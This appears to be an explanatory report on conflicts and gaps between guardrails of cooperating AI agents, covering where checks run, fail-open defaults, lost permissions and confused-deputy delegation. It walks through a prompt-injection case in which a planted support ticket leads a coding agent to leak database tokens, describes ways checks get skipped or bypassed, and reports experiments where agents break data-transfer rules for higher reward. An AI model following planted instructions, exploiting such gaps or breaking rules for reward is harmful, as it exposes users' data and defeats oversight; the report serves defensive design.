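# Conflicts and gaps between the guardrails of cooperating AI agents

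## What guardrails are and who configures them

Guardrails are checks and limits that people set on what an AI agent may receive, say or do. A customer-service agent might have one guardrail that blocks abusive messages before the agent reads them, and another that holds every refund until an employee approves it. When several agents share a piece of work, each tends to have its own guardrails, and different teams or companies may have chosen them without consulting each other. Guardrails that work well for each agent alone can then contradict each other, leave a step unchecked, or together allow something each team wanted to prevent.

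### Agents, tool calls and handoffs

An agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) running inside a software loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study prepared for the Australian government by the research organisation Gradient Institute, divides the loop into planning, acting through tools and observing the outcome, after which the model plans again. The surrounding software turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. A program that sends one question to a model and prints the answer has no such loop, so it is not an agent.

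The model can look up a customer record or send an email only by writing a request for other software to do it. This request, called a tool call, includes the details, such as the customer's number or the email's text and address. Some tool calls only read information, while others change something outside the model, and a payment or a deletion may be impossible to undo.

A handoff is the point where one agent passes a task, a message or control to another. The sending agent may write ordinary prose or fill in a form with fixed fields, such as a claim number and an amount. Agents can also affect each other without direct messages, for instance by reading and writing the same file.

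### Training and external checks

Developers train their models to refuse some requests and to follow certain principles. Training makes this behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested models on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found that 52% of runs with GPT-4o and 20% of runs with GPT-5 broke a security or safety requirement. Both models are old, and a current one may well do better. But a company that fears even one leaked patient database or irreversible transaction needs to know whether it can rule an action out, and a lower failure rate doesn't show that it can.

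A guardrail operates separately from the model's training. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a common arrangement for tool calls. The model proposes a call, and the guardrail compares it with what the user asked for before the software executes it. If they do not match, the guardrail blocks the call, and the user is asked to confirm or clarify. A guardrail's decision on one event is called a verdict, which is typically to allow, ask for confirmation or block.

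Instructions in an agent's prompt, the text a developer gives the model before work starts, belong to neither group because they do not change the model's training and nothing enforces them. Hong and colleagues mention an airline agent that could cancel a flight the passenger had already taken, because the rule against doing so was only in the prompt.

Researchers differ on which guardrails count as internal to a model and which as external. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) separates intrinsic guardrails, which shape what a model tends to do, from external ones, which limit what the agent can do. It counts classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as violent or harmless, as intrinsic. That fits poorly with the question of who configures what, because a team can add, remove or retune a classifier without changing the agent's own model, as it can with any other outside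 check. A classifier that screens an agent's messages is therefore an external guardrail too.

### The parts of a guardrail configuration

A guardrail configuration consists of the settings that determine what a guardrail checks, when it runs, how strict it is and what happens after a violation. Products use different terms for these settings, but the settings themselves are largely the same.

Part of configuring a guardrail is choosing the events that trigger it. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, customers can place checks at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. For each point, they choose which risks to look for, such as violent content, personal information, or hidden instructions that try to take over the agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes similar input, output and tool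 guardrails, but input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final reply. The guide also covers human approval. For example, if an agent tries to cancel an order, the software records a pending approval instead of running the tool, then resumes the same run once someone has approved or rejected the cancellation.

A guardrail can test an action with a rule or with a model. A rule is ordinary code that checks, for example, whether someone has approved a refund above $50, and it gives the same answer every time. A classifier, or a second language model acting as a judge, instead estimates whether something is harmful. This suits matters that nobody can spell out in advance, but some of the estimates will be wrong. Hong and colleagues found that rules could enforce 74% of the requirements in three benchmarks, nearly always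 with simple checks such as validating the details of a tool call. When the requirements were only in the prompt, agents violated the enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Rules removed a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because a blocked call led the agent to try something else. However, these agents had narrow jobs and written policies, and the 74% may not carry over to agents with open-ended work. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 85% stated no requirement precise enough to verify.

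A classifier also needs a threshold, the score or severity at which it counts something as a violation. In Foundry, "low" is the stricter setting because it flags content of low severity and everything worse, while "high" flags only the most severe content. Some errors remain at any threshold. A miss is a harmful event that the guardrail lets through, and a false refusal is a legitimate event that it blocks. Making a classifier stricter generally reduces misses but increases false refusals.

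The configuration also determines what happens after a violation. Foundry can label a model's flagged content and let it through, but it always blocks flagged content for agents. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a violation in OpenAI's guardrails library stops execution by default, but developers can suppress the stop and write their own response. For tool violations, according to the library's *Quickstart*, the default is to reject the call and let the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. A stricter setting halts the whole run.

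A check can itself break, for example because the configuration names a model that does not exist. By default, OpenAI's library treats a broken check as one that found no violation and lets the request continue. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe", though engineers may call it failing open. A "fail-secure" mode raises an error instead. Despite the library's default, OpenAI recommends that agents doing cybersecurity work not go ahead with an action if its review times out or is unavailable.

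Guardrail configurations change, so teams need to keep versions of them. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes how a team on Amazon's cloud platform edits a working draft, saves a snapshot of it as a version when satisfied, and points its application at that version. Teams can compare versions before switching, and an investigator who knows the version number can tell which settings produced a decision.

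The last part is the configuration owner, the team or organisation entitled to change the settings. Changing them in Foundry requires a particular account role, and Microsoft notes that a newly assigned guardrail takes effect immediately. The owner's settings may not be the ones in force. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model beneath it, and an agent without one inherits the model's. A developer can also override the stored setting for a single call by naming a different guardrail in the request to the model. Permission to edit a setting is separate from responsibility for it, and Reid and colleagues argue that every agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its guardrails as well as its actions.

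### Why each agent has its own settings

The most obvious reason guardrails differ is that agents do different jobs. Microsoft tells customers to tailor guardrails to each agent and to run its set-up questionnaire separately for each, even when the agents use the same model. The questions cover who will use the agent, where its inputs come from, whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it calls outside tools, takes consequential actions or writes code. An agent for the public gets stricter filtering than one for employees, and an agent that calls outside tools gets a check on what they return. This advice is reasonable for a single agent, but none of the questions covers the guardrails of other agents that will send it work or receive its results. Microsoft also estimates that each point checked adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds of delay, which gives a team some reason to leave out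 checks that its own agent doesn't seem to need.

Dividing an organisation into business units has the same effect. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) observes that business units automate their own domains independently, although their work overlaps. For example, a personnel agent that processes a new employee has to coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up pay. The paper warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

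Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) reports that organisations have an average of 12 agents, and that 83% of organisations say most or all of their teams have adopted agents. The survey reached 1,050 IT professionals, according to Computer Weekly's *Governance lags agentic AI adoption in the UK, says Salesforce*. Salesforce sells software for connecting agents and has an interest in large numbers. The figures also give little indication of how many agents work together. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies for their 2026 study, they found that most had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The exceptions included coding tools that start worker agents, and customer-service systems in which one agent routes a query to a specialist. Even in these systems, often only one agent was active at a time.

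Guardrail settings are further divided among vendors. Techzine, apparently reporting on the same survey, gives the mix as about 36% ready-made agents, 34% agents built into other platforms and 30% self-built. A company with such a mix may have no single place to configure all its agents' guardrails. Microsoft, for example, applies Foundry's guardrails only to agents developed in Foundry's own agent service, not to other agents that a customer has registered to manage in Foundry. IMDA, the Singapore government body behind a framework for agentic AI, advises organisations to define who is responsible for what, both among their own staff and with outside vendors, because many parties are involved over an agent's lifecycle.

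### Three tiers of governance

Whether anyone can reconcile the agents' separate guardrail settings depends on who has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose rules on all of them. For instance, it could run a central policy service that stores the rules for many agents and either enforces them or distributes them for enforcement. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Each organisation still governs only its own agents. In open environments, there is no central authority. An agent interacts with unknown agents over public infrastructure,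 and its owner has to assume that any of them might be hostile.

When no single party governs all the agents, an organisation will often deal with opaque agents, meaning it can see their messages but not their internal steps or settings. To change another party's guardrails, it needs an agreement or shared infrastructure, because it cannot order the change itself.

Reid and colleagues treat an agent that a vendor runs on a company's behalf as the company's own, so buying an agent does not by itself move a system out of singular governance. A customer can move it out without telling anyone, by using a personal agent to write to the company's service desk, because the system then includes an agent that the company does not govern. Reid and colleagues also let "organisation" mean any unit with governing authority, down to a division or a team, so a single firm can contain a federation.

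### An example with three agents

Suppose that a company answers customers' requests with three agents, and a different team configures each.

| Agent | What it does | What its team has configured |
|---|---|---|
| Front agent | Receives the customer's request and sends the final reply | Checks on the request and on the final reply |
| Records agent | Looks up customer information | Permission to read every customer record; account numbers masked in whatever it passes on |
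| Mail agent | Sends messages outside the company | Permission to write to any outside address; rejection of any message that lacks a full account number |

A customer asks the company to send an account summary to an accountant. The front agent's guardrail checks the request, and the front agent hands the task to the records agent. The records agent fetches the record with a tool call, masks the account number and gives the mail agent a summary to send. Finally, the front agent writes a reply to the customer, and its guardrail checks the reply.

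Each team can defend its choices. The front team deals with the public, so it monitors what comes in and goes out. The records team cannot know in advance which customer will write, so its agent needs access to all the records, and masking protects the numbers. The mail team wants recipients to be able to match a message to an account.

This is formally singular governance, since one company deploys all three agents. If nobody above the teams uses the authority to change all three configurations, the arrangement works more like a small federation. In either case, the joint configuration determines the outcome of the customer's request. The joint configuration consists of the guardrail configurations of all the cooperating agents and the routes between them.

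A joint configuration can fail in several ways even when every agent follows its own settings. An unchecked step, or coverage gap, is an event that some guardrail should check but none does. Permissions get lost when a task moves to another agent without the limits or approvals that came with the original request. A combination is unsafe when settings that are harmless in each agent alone let the agents do harm together. Rules are contradictory, which is also called a rule conflict, when no action can satisfy both or when they give different verdicts on the same event. Errors accumulate when the misses or false refusals of several guardrails add up over the same task.

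## Points in a workflow that no guardrail checks

A workflow can have coverage gaps even when every agent has guardrails, because a guardrail runs only at the points allowed by its framework, the software library or platform used to build the agents. Each framework has its own rules about which agents, tools and messages a check applies to. A team that attaches a check in the wrong place may get no warning that it never runs.

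### Where OpenAI's guardrails run

As of November 2026, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, runs an agent's input guardrails only if that agent is first in the workflow, and its output guardrails only if it is last. Tool guardrails run only on the function tools (tools that developers write as ordinary code) they are attached to.

OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the March 2026 documentation for the TypeScript version, says that guardrails are attached to individual agents because "different agents often require different guardrails". It adds that input guardrails are meant for user input. This works less well in a chain, where an agent in the middle gets its input from another agent, which may have just read a web page or a customer's file. No input guardrail checks that text, though it can be as risky as anything a user types.

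Tool guardrails do not cover hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files, although these can do more damage than most functions a developer would write. For edits and shell commands, OpenAI points developers to human approval instead.

OpenAI advises developers not to rely only on input and output guardrails when a manager agent delegates to other agents. It recommends that they "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect." A side effect is a change outside the model, such as a sent email. Validation there works because the email has to pass through the sending tool, whichever agents handled the task before.

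Other toolkits offer more places for a check. In June 2026, agentgateway (2026), a project that builds a network gateway for agents, listed eight in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: the agent's startup, the incoming request, the points before and after each model call and each tool call, the final response and the shutdown. The gateway covers the four around model and tool calls, and developers have to cover the rest some other way. None of the eight is specifically a handoff, so whether a handoff gets a check probably depends on whether the software treats it as a new request, a tool call or neither.

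### The account summary, event by event

Suppose the company with the front, records and mail agents builds them with OpenAI's SDK, and each team writes its checks as input or output guardrails on its own agent. The records team's output guardrail masks account numbers, and the mail team's input guardrail rejects anything without a full account number. A customer again asks the company to send an account summary to an accountant.

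| Event | What the teams expect to run | What runs | What runs after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Front agent's input guardrail | Front agent's input guardrail | Front agent's input guardrail |
| The front agent hands the task to the records agent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The records agent reads the database | Nothing | Nothing | Check on the lookup tool: this customer's record only, number masked |
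| The records agent hands the summary to the mail agent | Masking, then the account-number rule | Nothing, because the records agent is not last and the mail agent is not first | Nothing |
| The mail agent sends the email | Nothing further | Nothing | Check on the sending tool: recipient and contents, with human approval for a new address |
| The mail agent returns control to the front agent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
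| The front agent replies to the customer | Front agent's output guardrail | Front agent's output guardrail | Front agent's output guardrail |

Before the repair, the email, which contains the full account number, goes unchecked to whatever address the mail agent put in the tool call. The agent could have mistyped the address or taken an old one from the customer's file, and no guardrail would compare it with the request. The front agent then tells the customer that the summary is on its way, which passes the final check because it is harmless. The front team's log shows two checks with no violations.

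Testing each agent separately would not have exposed the gap. An agent that runs alone is both the first and the last in its chain, so its input and output guardrails both run. Both guardrails stop running once someone places the agent between two others.

The repair follows OpenAI's advice. The records team moves the masking into the lookup tool, so no agent ever holds the full number. The mail team attaches a guardrail to the sending tool that compares the recipient with the address the customer gave and looks for data that shouldn't leave. If the address is new, the software pauses until an employee approves the email. OpenAI's approvals also work after a handoff, or inside an agent that another agent uses as a tool, so the mail agent's position no longer matters. (Whether this customer was entitled to make the request is a separate question about authority.)

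The handoffs are still unchecked. This is acceptable here because a handoff changes nothing outside the system, and both tools that handle customer data are now checked. It would not be acceptable if the mail agent also had the built-in shell tool, because the agent could then send data out through the shell, which tool guardrails don't cover.

The repair also reveals a problem that nobody could have noticed while neither check was running. If the mail team moves its old account-number rule to the sending tool, the rule will reject every summary that the records team has masked.

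### Whether one agent's guardrails cover another

Other products have different rules for passing guardrails from one level to another. The table compares Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), Microsoft Foundry, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can delegate work to subagents. Its sources are Google's ADK guide *Plugins*, Microsoft's overview of Foundry guardrails, and Anthropic's descriptions of Claude Code. In Claude Code, a hook is a check or other program that runs at a set moment, such as before a tool call, and a permission mode determines what the agent may do without asking the user.

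| Product and date | An agent with no settings of its own | An agent with its own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, November 2026 | Plugins registered for the whole application cover it | Plugins run first, and if one returns a result, the agent's own check does not run |
| Microsoft Foundry, June 2026 | It inherits the guardrail of the model beneath it | Its guardrail replaces the model's completely |
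| Claude Code, November 2026 | It inherits the session's permission rules, permission mode and hooks | Its hooks run as well as the session's, but the session's permission mode often overrides its own |

In Google's kit, ADK, developers can also write callbacks, which are checks on a single agent. tRPC Group, which has a similar framework, notes that a callback meant to apply everywhere must be attached to every agent, so any agent the developer forgets goes without that check. Plugins avoid this problem, but their order matters. Google suggests using them both to enforce policy and to return stored answers to repeated requests. In Python, ADK runs plugins in order and stops at the first one that returns a result. If the plugin for stored answers comes first and finds a match, neither the policy plugin's check at that point nor the agent's own callback runs. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent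 Studio* (undated) describes a simpler design, in which guardrails belong to the whole workflow and apply to every run.

Foundry's replacement rule can remove checks as well as change them. In Microsoft's example, a model's guardrail scans input and output for violent content. The agent's own guardrail does the same at a different severity but has no controls for tool calls. The agent's severity applies, and nothing scans what the agent sends to a tool or gets back.

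A control can also be turned on in an agent's Foundry guardrail but have no effect. Microsoft lists spotlighting as one of two preview features that work for models but not yet for agents. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model is less likely to treat it as instructions. Yet Microsoft's guided setup (undated) turns it on when a customer reports that an agent calls external tools. The two descriptions may come from different stages of the product. If both were current, a customer who accepted the recommendation would have spotlighting turned on, but it wouldn't protect the agent.

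These rules have changed quickly. In September 2025, a moderator on Microsoft's support forum told a customer that content filters could be attached only to models, not to agents (Parashar, 2025). A team that followed this advice had a working filter on its model, but would lose that filter for any agent to which a colleague later assigned a guardrail.

As of November 2026, Claude Code applies the strictest matching rule to tool permissions. It checks rules that deny a tool first, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow it, so a narrow permission cannot create an exception to a broad prohibition. With permission modes, the stricter setting doesn't always apply. If the main session is in a mode that skips most prompts, its subagents run in that mode too, even if their own settings specify a stricter one. If the main session is in the ordinary manual mode, a subagent's own mode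 usually applies, but the subagent can't give itself the mode that skips prompts.

In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user and applies the main session's rules to the subagents' tool calls. It also reviews a subagent's final report before delivery. According to Anthropic, it reviews each message that Claude sends to another agent as well. These reviews cover handoffs that went unchecked in the OpenAI example.

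A subagent can also run without the hooks that its author wrote for it. Claude Code ignores them if the subagent comes from a plugin (an installable add-on). It also skips them if the subagent comes from a project folder that the user hasn't marked as trusted, and it records the error only in a debug log. Skipping these hooks makes sense because a hook is a program, and running one from an untrusted folder is dangerous. But Claude Code could refuse to start the subagent instead of running it without its guardrail.

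Documentation can also be wrong. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs*, online by June 2026, reports that subagents started by a workflow inherited the mode of the user's session, although Anthropic's documentation stated that they would run in a restricted mode regardless of the session's mode. The subagents could therefore run commands with fewer restrictions than documented.

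### Protections that end with one tool or product

A guardrail is often triggered by the name of a tool, so it may miss the same change made with a different tool. Anthropic's example, as of November 2026, is a hook that protects files named .env, which often hold passwords, from Claude Code's writing and editing tools. The hook doesn't run if Claude changes the file with a shell command. For this case, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which restricts what a running command can reach.

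A tool's name can also change depending on how it is connected. Claude Code can connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside software. A database tool might be called mcp__db__query when a user connects it directly. If a plugin named my-plugin supplies it, the name becomes mcp__plugin_my-plugin_db__query, and Anthropic warns that a hook written for the short server name never runs for it. A team could lose the check by switching to the plugin version of a tool, even if it didn't edit any guardrails.

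One setting can also override another. Anthropic's library for building agents lets a developer supply a function that decides whether to approve a tool call. According to Anthropic, in the mode that bypasses permissions, the software approves calls before it reaches that function. The TypeScript version of the library prints a warning.

Moving work between products creates the same kind of gap. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a feature called Auto-review that evaluates actions, but as of November 2026 applications built with the Agents SDK do not inherit it, and OpenAI tells developers to add their own review. Even within one product, guardrails can depend on where the agent runs. Claude Code sessions in the cloud do not read the settings file on a user's own computer, so a hook stored only in that file protects local sessions but not cloud ones. An organisation can avoid this gap by keeping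 the hook in the project's shared settings or in administrator-controlled settings, though it then has to confirm that those settings reach the cloud environment.

### Verdicts that arrive too late

A blocking check makes the agent wait for the result, while a parallel check runs as the agent works, which saves time but may let a tool act before the check finishes. In the March 2026 documentation for OpenAI's TypeScript library, input guardrails run in parallel by default, and OpenAI notes that the model may already have run tools when a guardrail finds a violation. If a guardrail needed three seconds to classify a request and the agent needed two to cancel an order, the guardrail would stop the run one second after the order was cancelled.

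Developers can make the check blocking with one setting. OpenAI recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more. In a chain of agents, the first agent's team can't easily make that judgment alone. In the example, the records agent may have read the database and the mail agent may have written to the accountant before a parallel check finishes, yet the check seems safe if the team considers only the front agent, which changes nothing itself.

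OpenAI's separate guardrails library splits checks into stages. As of November 2025, "preflight" checks run before the model call and "input" checks run alongside it. OpenAI's example of a preflight check is masking personal information, and its example of an input check is detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Moving the same check from one stage to the other changes what it can prevent.

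Claude Code's hooks normally make the agent wait, but a developer can let one run asynchronously. Such a hook can't block anything because the agent has already moved on, and Anthropic recommends the option only for side tasks such as logging. A developer can more easily create a similar gap by accident, by writing a hook that hands its decision to a background process and exits. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a refusal from that process comes too late to stop the tool call.

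The order of checks can also leave the final version of an action unreviewed. In Claude Code's auto mode, a hook might change a tool call after the reviewing model has approved it. Claude Code can then deny the call, because the model approved a different version.

### Checks that crash or time out

When a check produces no verdict, the software can let the action proceed (fail open), as OpenAI's guardrails library does, or stop it (fail closed). Most Claude Code hooks also fail open as of November 2026, although the action still has to pass any other permission rules. For example, if someone mistypes the path to a hook's script, the hook never runs and so can't block the action. A script that ends with exit code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, doesn't block the action either, because Claude Code reserves code 2 for that.

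Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code users can set "onFailure" to "block" so that a hook that runs a command or contacts a web service fails closed. This doesn't work for every hook. The setting has no effect on one that runs when a subagent finishes, for example, because blocking at that point sends Claude back to work, and Claude can't repair the broken hook.

Even Anthropic's own mechanisms differ in how they handle failures. In its library for building agents, a check that runs before a tool call allows the call if the check crashes but blocks it if the check times out. In auto mode, Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server is reviewing actions and returns no verdict on that one. Google's ADK neither allows nor blocks the action by itself. In Python, an error in a plugin reaches the developer's application as an exception, so the result depends on how the application handles it.

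These differences matter when several agents rely on the same service. Suppose the repaired lookup tool and sending tool both call the same classifier, and it goes down. If the lookup check fails closed, the task stops before the records agent reads anything. If the lookup check fails open and the sending check fails closed, the data reaches the mail agent but stays inside the company. If both fail open, the email leaves unchecked, as it did before the repair.

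Failing closed everywhere would prevent this, but an outage would then halt all legitimate work. A team can reserve it for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending the email, and let a harmless lookup proceed when its check doesn't complete. The team should also confirm that the setting works. Anthropic suggests pointing the hook at a script that doesn't exist, then asking Claude to list the files in a folder. Claude Code blocks the command if the hook fails closed and shows the list if it doesn't.

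## Permissions and context lost when agents delegate

A check on the lookup tool can restrict the records agent to "this customer's record" only if the check can identify which customer made the request. The customer spoke to the front agent, but the call comes from the records agent, which has permission to look up every customer. Unless something links the call to the person who started the task, the records agent can fetch data for people who have no right to it.

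### The confused deputy

An agent that lacks a permission asks an agent that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as authorised. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

The term "confused deputy" is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information.

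According to Hardy, the code that wrote the output was correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission. After that, the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the company and the user, and could not specify whose authority it was using for a particular file.

Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents especially prone to this. Developers generally don't train a model to question the authority of whoever prompts it, and a message from another agent reaches the model as a prompt. An agent that accepts requests in ordinary prose may also use any of its tools on another agent's behalf, whereas the compiler's user could supply only a file name. Even without an attacker, if the front agent copies the wrong customer number into a handoff, the records agent will probably look up the wrong customer.

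Reid and colleagues also describe a variant in which the agent that lacks the permission starts a new agent, configures it to have the permission and gives it the task. This can happen only if the framework lets agents start other agents, and its inheritance rules then affect what the new agent may do.

### Combining the permissions of everyone in the chain

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) finds fault with two simple policies. If every agent inherits the full authority of the person who started the task, a manager who asks an agent to summarise a contract also gives that agent the power to sign it. If every agent works only under its own identity, it may lack a permission that the task needs. The records agent's own identity, by contrast, gives it far more access than any one customer's task needs.

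A safer rule allows an action only if the original requester, every delegating agent and the acting agent all have permission for it. In set notation, the permission in force at time *t* is the intersection

*E(t) = R(t) ∩ D₁(t) ∩ … ∩ Dₙ(t) ∩ A(t)*

Here *R* is the set of actions that the original requester may take or ask for, *D₁* to *Dₙ* are the corresponding sets for the agents that pass the task along, and *A* is what the acting agent may do. Adding an agent to the chain can shrink *E* but never enlarge it, so an agent gains no permissions by starting a new agent with broader ones.

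Each party's set has to include the actions it is allowed to request as well as those it can carry out itself. The front agent has no database tool, so if its set contained only what it could do itself, the intersection would contain no lookups and the company could never answer a customer.

An agent can also pass on fewer permissions than it has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a retrieval agent that is asked for a summary and should not inherit permission to write. Similarly, a browser agent allowed to read one page should not gain permission to submit forms. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions this way at every delegation. This matters most when the requester has broad permissions, because the intersection of several broad permissions is still broad.

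### A customer entitled only to their own record

Suppose Ana, a signed-in customer, asks the company to send her account summary to her accountant, but the front agent's handoff contains the customer number of another customer, Ben.

| Proposed action | Ana | Front agent | Records agent | Verdict if only the records agent's permissions count | Verdict from the intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
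| Read Ana's record | May request | May request | May do | Allow | Allow |
| Read Ben's record | May not request | May request | May do | Allow | Block |
| Read every customer's record at once | May not request | May not request | May do | Allow | Block |
| Change Ana's postal address | May request | May request | May not do | Block | Block |

If only the records agent's permissions are checked, the agent reads Ben's record, masks his account number and passes the summary on. The mail agent then sends Ben's balance and transactions to Ana's accountant. The recipient check passes because the address is the one Ana gave. If the database log identifies only the records agent, it shows that agent reading a record it had permission to read.

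With the intersection, the lookup tool blocks the call because Ana may not request Ben's record. This works only if the tool gets Ana's identity from a source the agents can't rewrite. When she signs in, the company's software can issue a signed token with her customer number and attach it to the task. The tool verifies the signature and compares the number in the token with the number in the call. If the tool took the requester's identity from the front agent's message, it would calculate the intersection for Ben and allow the lookup.

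GitHub, the software-hosting company, gives similar advice about servers that connect agents to tools on behalf of many users. It warns of a confused deputy problem, in which a legitimate user might inadvertently get the server to open someone else's data. It tells developers to validate the identity in a token before trusting it.

The rule judges one action at a time, so it does not stop permitted actions from doing harm in combination.

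### Checking again at each privileged action

The permissions in the formula depend on time because people can change them while agents are working. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Several days into the negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its access management system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Since the seller is another company, the buyer can't simply cancel and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

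Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a new check at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay, a retry or a change of context. In Ana's task, the lookup and the email are both privileged actions. If the company locks her account between them because it suspects someone has stolen her password, only a new check at the sending tool will stop the email.

Agents can use tokens to pass permissions along with a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which links tokens into a chain that records identity, narrowed permissions and where the authority came from. Such tokens resemble what Hardy called capabilities, which both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. A user who couldn't write to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler. But a token issued on Monday can still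 show Monday's spending limit on Wednesday, unless it expires quickly or the tool also checks that it is still valid.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) instead proposes keeping delegations in a graph that the software evaluates whenever an agent attempts an action. In one example, an employee lets an email agent read her mailbox only while the agent operates inside the corporate network. A check at the start of the task would miss the agent leaving the network later. The graph can register the change, but every tool then depends on a shared system that has to be available and up to date.

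### What the extra checks cost

Suppose a task involves a customer, three agents and five privileged actions. Checking everyone's permissions once at the start takes four lookups, while checking them at every action takes up to twenty. A shared service can combine these lookups, but the tools still have to wait for its response.

A more serious drawback is that legitimate tasks fail when a permission is too narrow. Ana's permission might cover only accounts in her own name. If she also manages her father's account, the lookup tool will reject her request for it until someone records that authority. Staff who get many such complaints may give the agents broad exemptions, which would bring back the original problem.

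At the computer company, Hardy saw that each new rule letting programs open more files created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each added restriction broke other legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical "ands" and "ors".

Some tasks also need information that the requester isn't allowed to see. Before releasing a summary, the records agent might have to read a fraud warning on the account. Ana has no right to read it, so a strict intersection of permissions would block the lookup and therefore every summary. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, because it had to update its statistics file for the company no matter who ran it.

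The system should treat the company as the requester of the fraud check and Ana as the requester of the summary. The records agent then uses the company's authority to read the warning and Ana's to read her record, and the software keeps the warning out of the summary. Hardy's company tried something similar by letting the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. An agent that writes its own requests should not be free to choose the authority, or it could read Ben's record by labelling the lookup as company business. The tool can instead set which authority each kind of call uses.

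### The Supabase case

In Supabase, a database service for software developers, row-level security rules determine which rows each account may read or change. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a review of security in the Model Context Protocol, describes a case in which an agent's credential let it bypass those rules.

An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions addressed to an AI agent. The support staff can't read the database table that holds secret access tokens, so the ticket does no harm while only they handle it. Later, a developer asks a coding agent to show the latest ticket. The agent connects to the database with the service_role credential, which row-level security does not restrict. It follows the instructions in the ticket, reads the secret tokens and posts them in the support thread, where the attacker can see them.

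This was a demonstration, although Gaire and colleagues call it an incident. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, writes that the security firm General Analysis imagined the scenario, and Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says no customer had reported such a leak. Supabase also denies that the connection bypasses row-level security, but concedes that it had higher privileges in this case. The two descriptions are compatible if the row-level security rules still applied to ordinary accounts but did not limit this credential.

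Gaire and colleagues classify the case as a confused deputy and a conflict between policies. The attacker had no access to the secret table, but the agent did. Limiting the agent to permissions the developer also had would probably not have prevented the leak, because the developer was a privileged user who may well have been allowed to read that table. Delegating only the permission to read tickets would have prevented it, because the agent needed neither the secret table nor the ability to post in order to show a ticket.

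The remedies restrict the agent's access to different degrees. Supabase recommends a read-only mode by default, which runs the agent's queries under a database account that cannot write. Willison points out that the agent then can't post in the thread, which removes the attacker's way of getting the data out. But Supabase acknowledges that hidden instructions could still make a read-only agent expose sensitive data. In September 2025, the company was planning access tokens with permissions for particular tools and data, and a connection that would apply a customer's existing row-level rules. These would come closer to giving the agent only the access its task needs.

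Gaire and colleagues also suggest telling the model about the database's rules, for instance by instructing it not to reveal confidential data. This may help, but it can't replace restricting the credential. Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any instructions the results contained, and found that the warnings reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

### Where a guard gets its record of permission

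Calculating the intersection of agents' permissions is no use if an agent can edit those permissions. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports experiments on this from POLIS, a research programme on the rules that govern groups of agents.

In the main experiment, a planning agent at an organisation called Alpha has a confidential file and a task that requires a specialist. It can delegate to a specialist inside Alpha or to one at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only after approval or, in some scenarios, after an authorised removal of sensitive content. Delegating directly to Beta earns 10 points, an approved transfer earns 9, and the internal route earns between 2 and 10, depending on the scenario, so the planner can gain by breaking the rule.

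The file has an original restriction and a visible policy label. In a quarter of the scenarios, an ordinary change to the file, such as relabelling it, can make the label permissive even though nobody has lifted the restriction. Abdullah X tested one guard that checked the label and another that checked the original restriction and any event that had legitimately changed it. Other tests used prompts with no guard, including a detailed prompt explaining that ordinary changes to a file do not remove its restriction.

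| Arrangement | Violations in 384 runs | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short prompt | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 95.1% |
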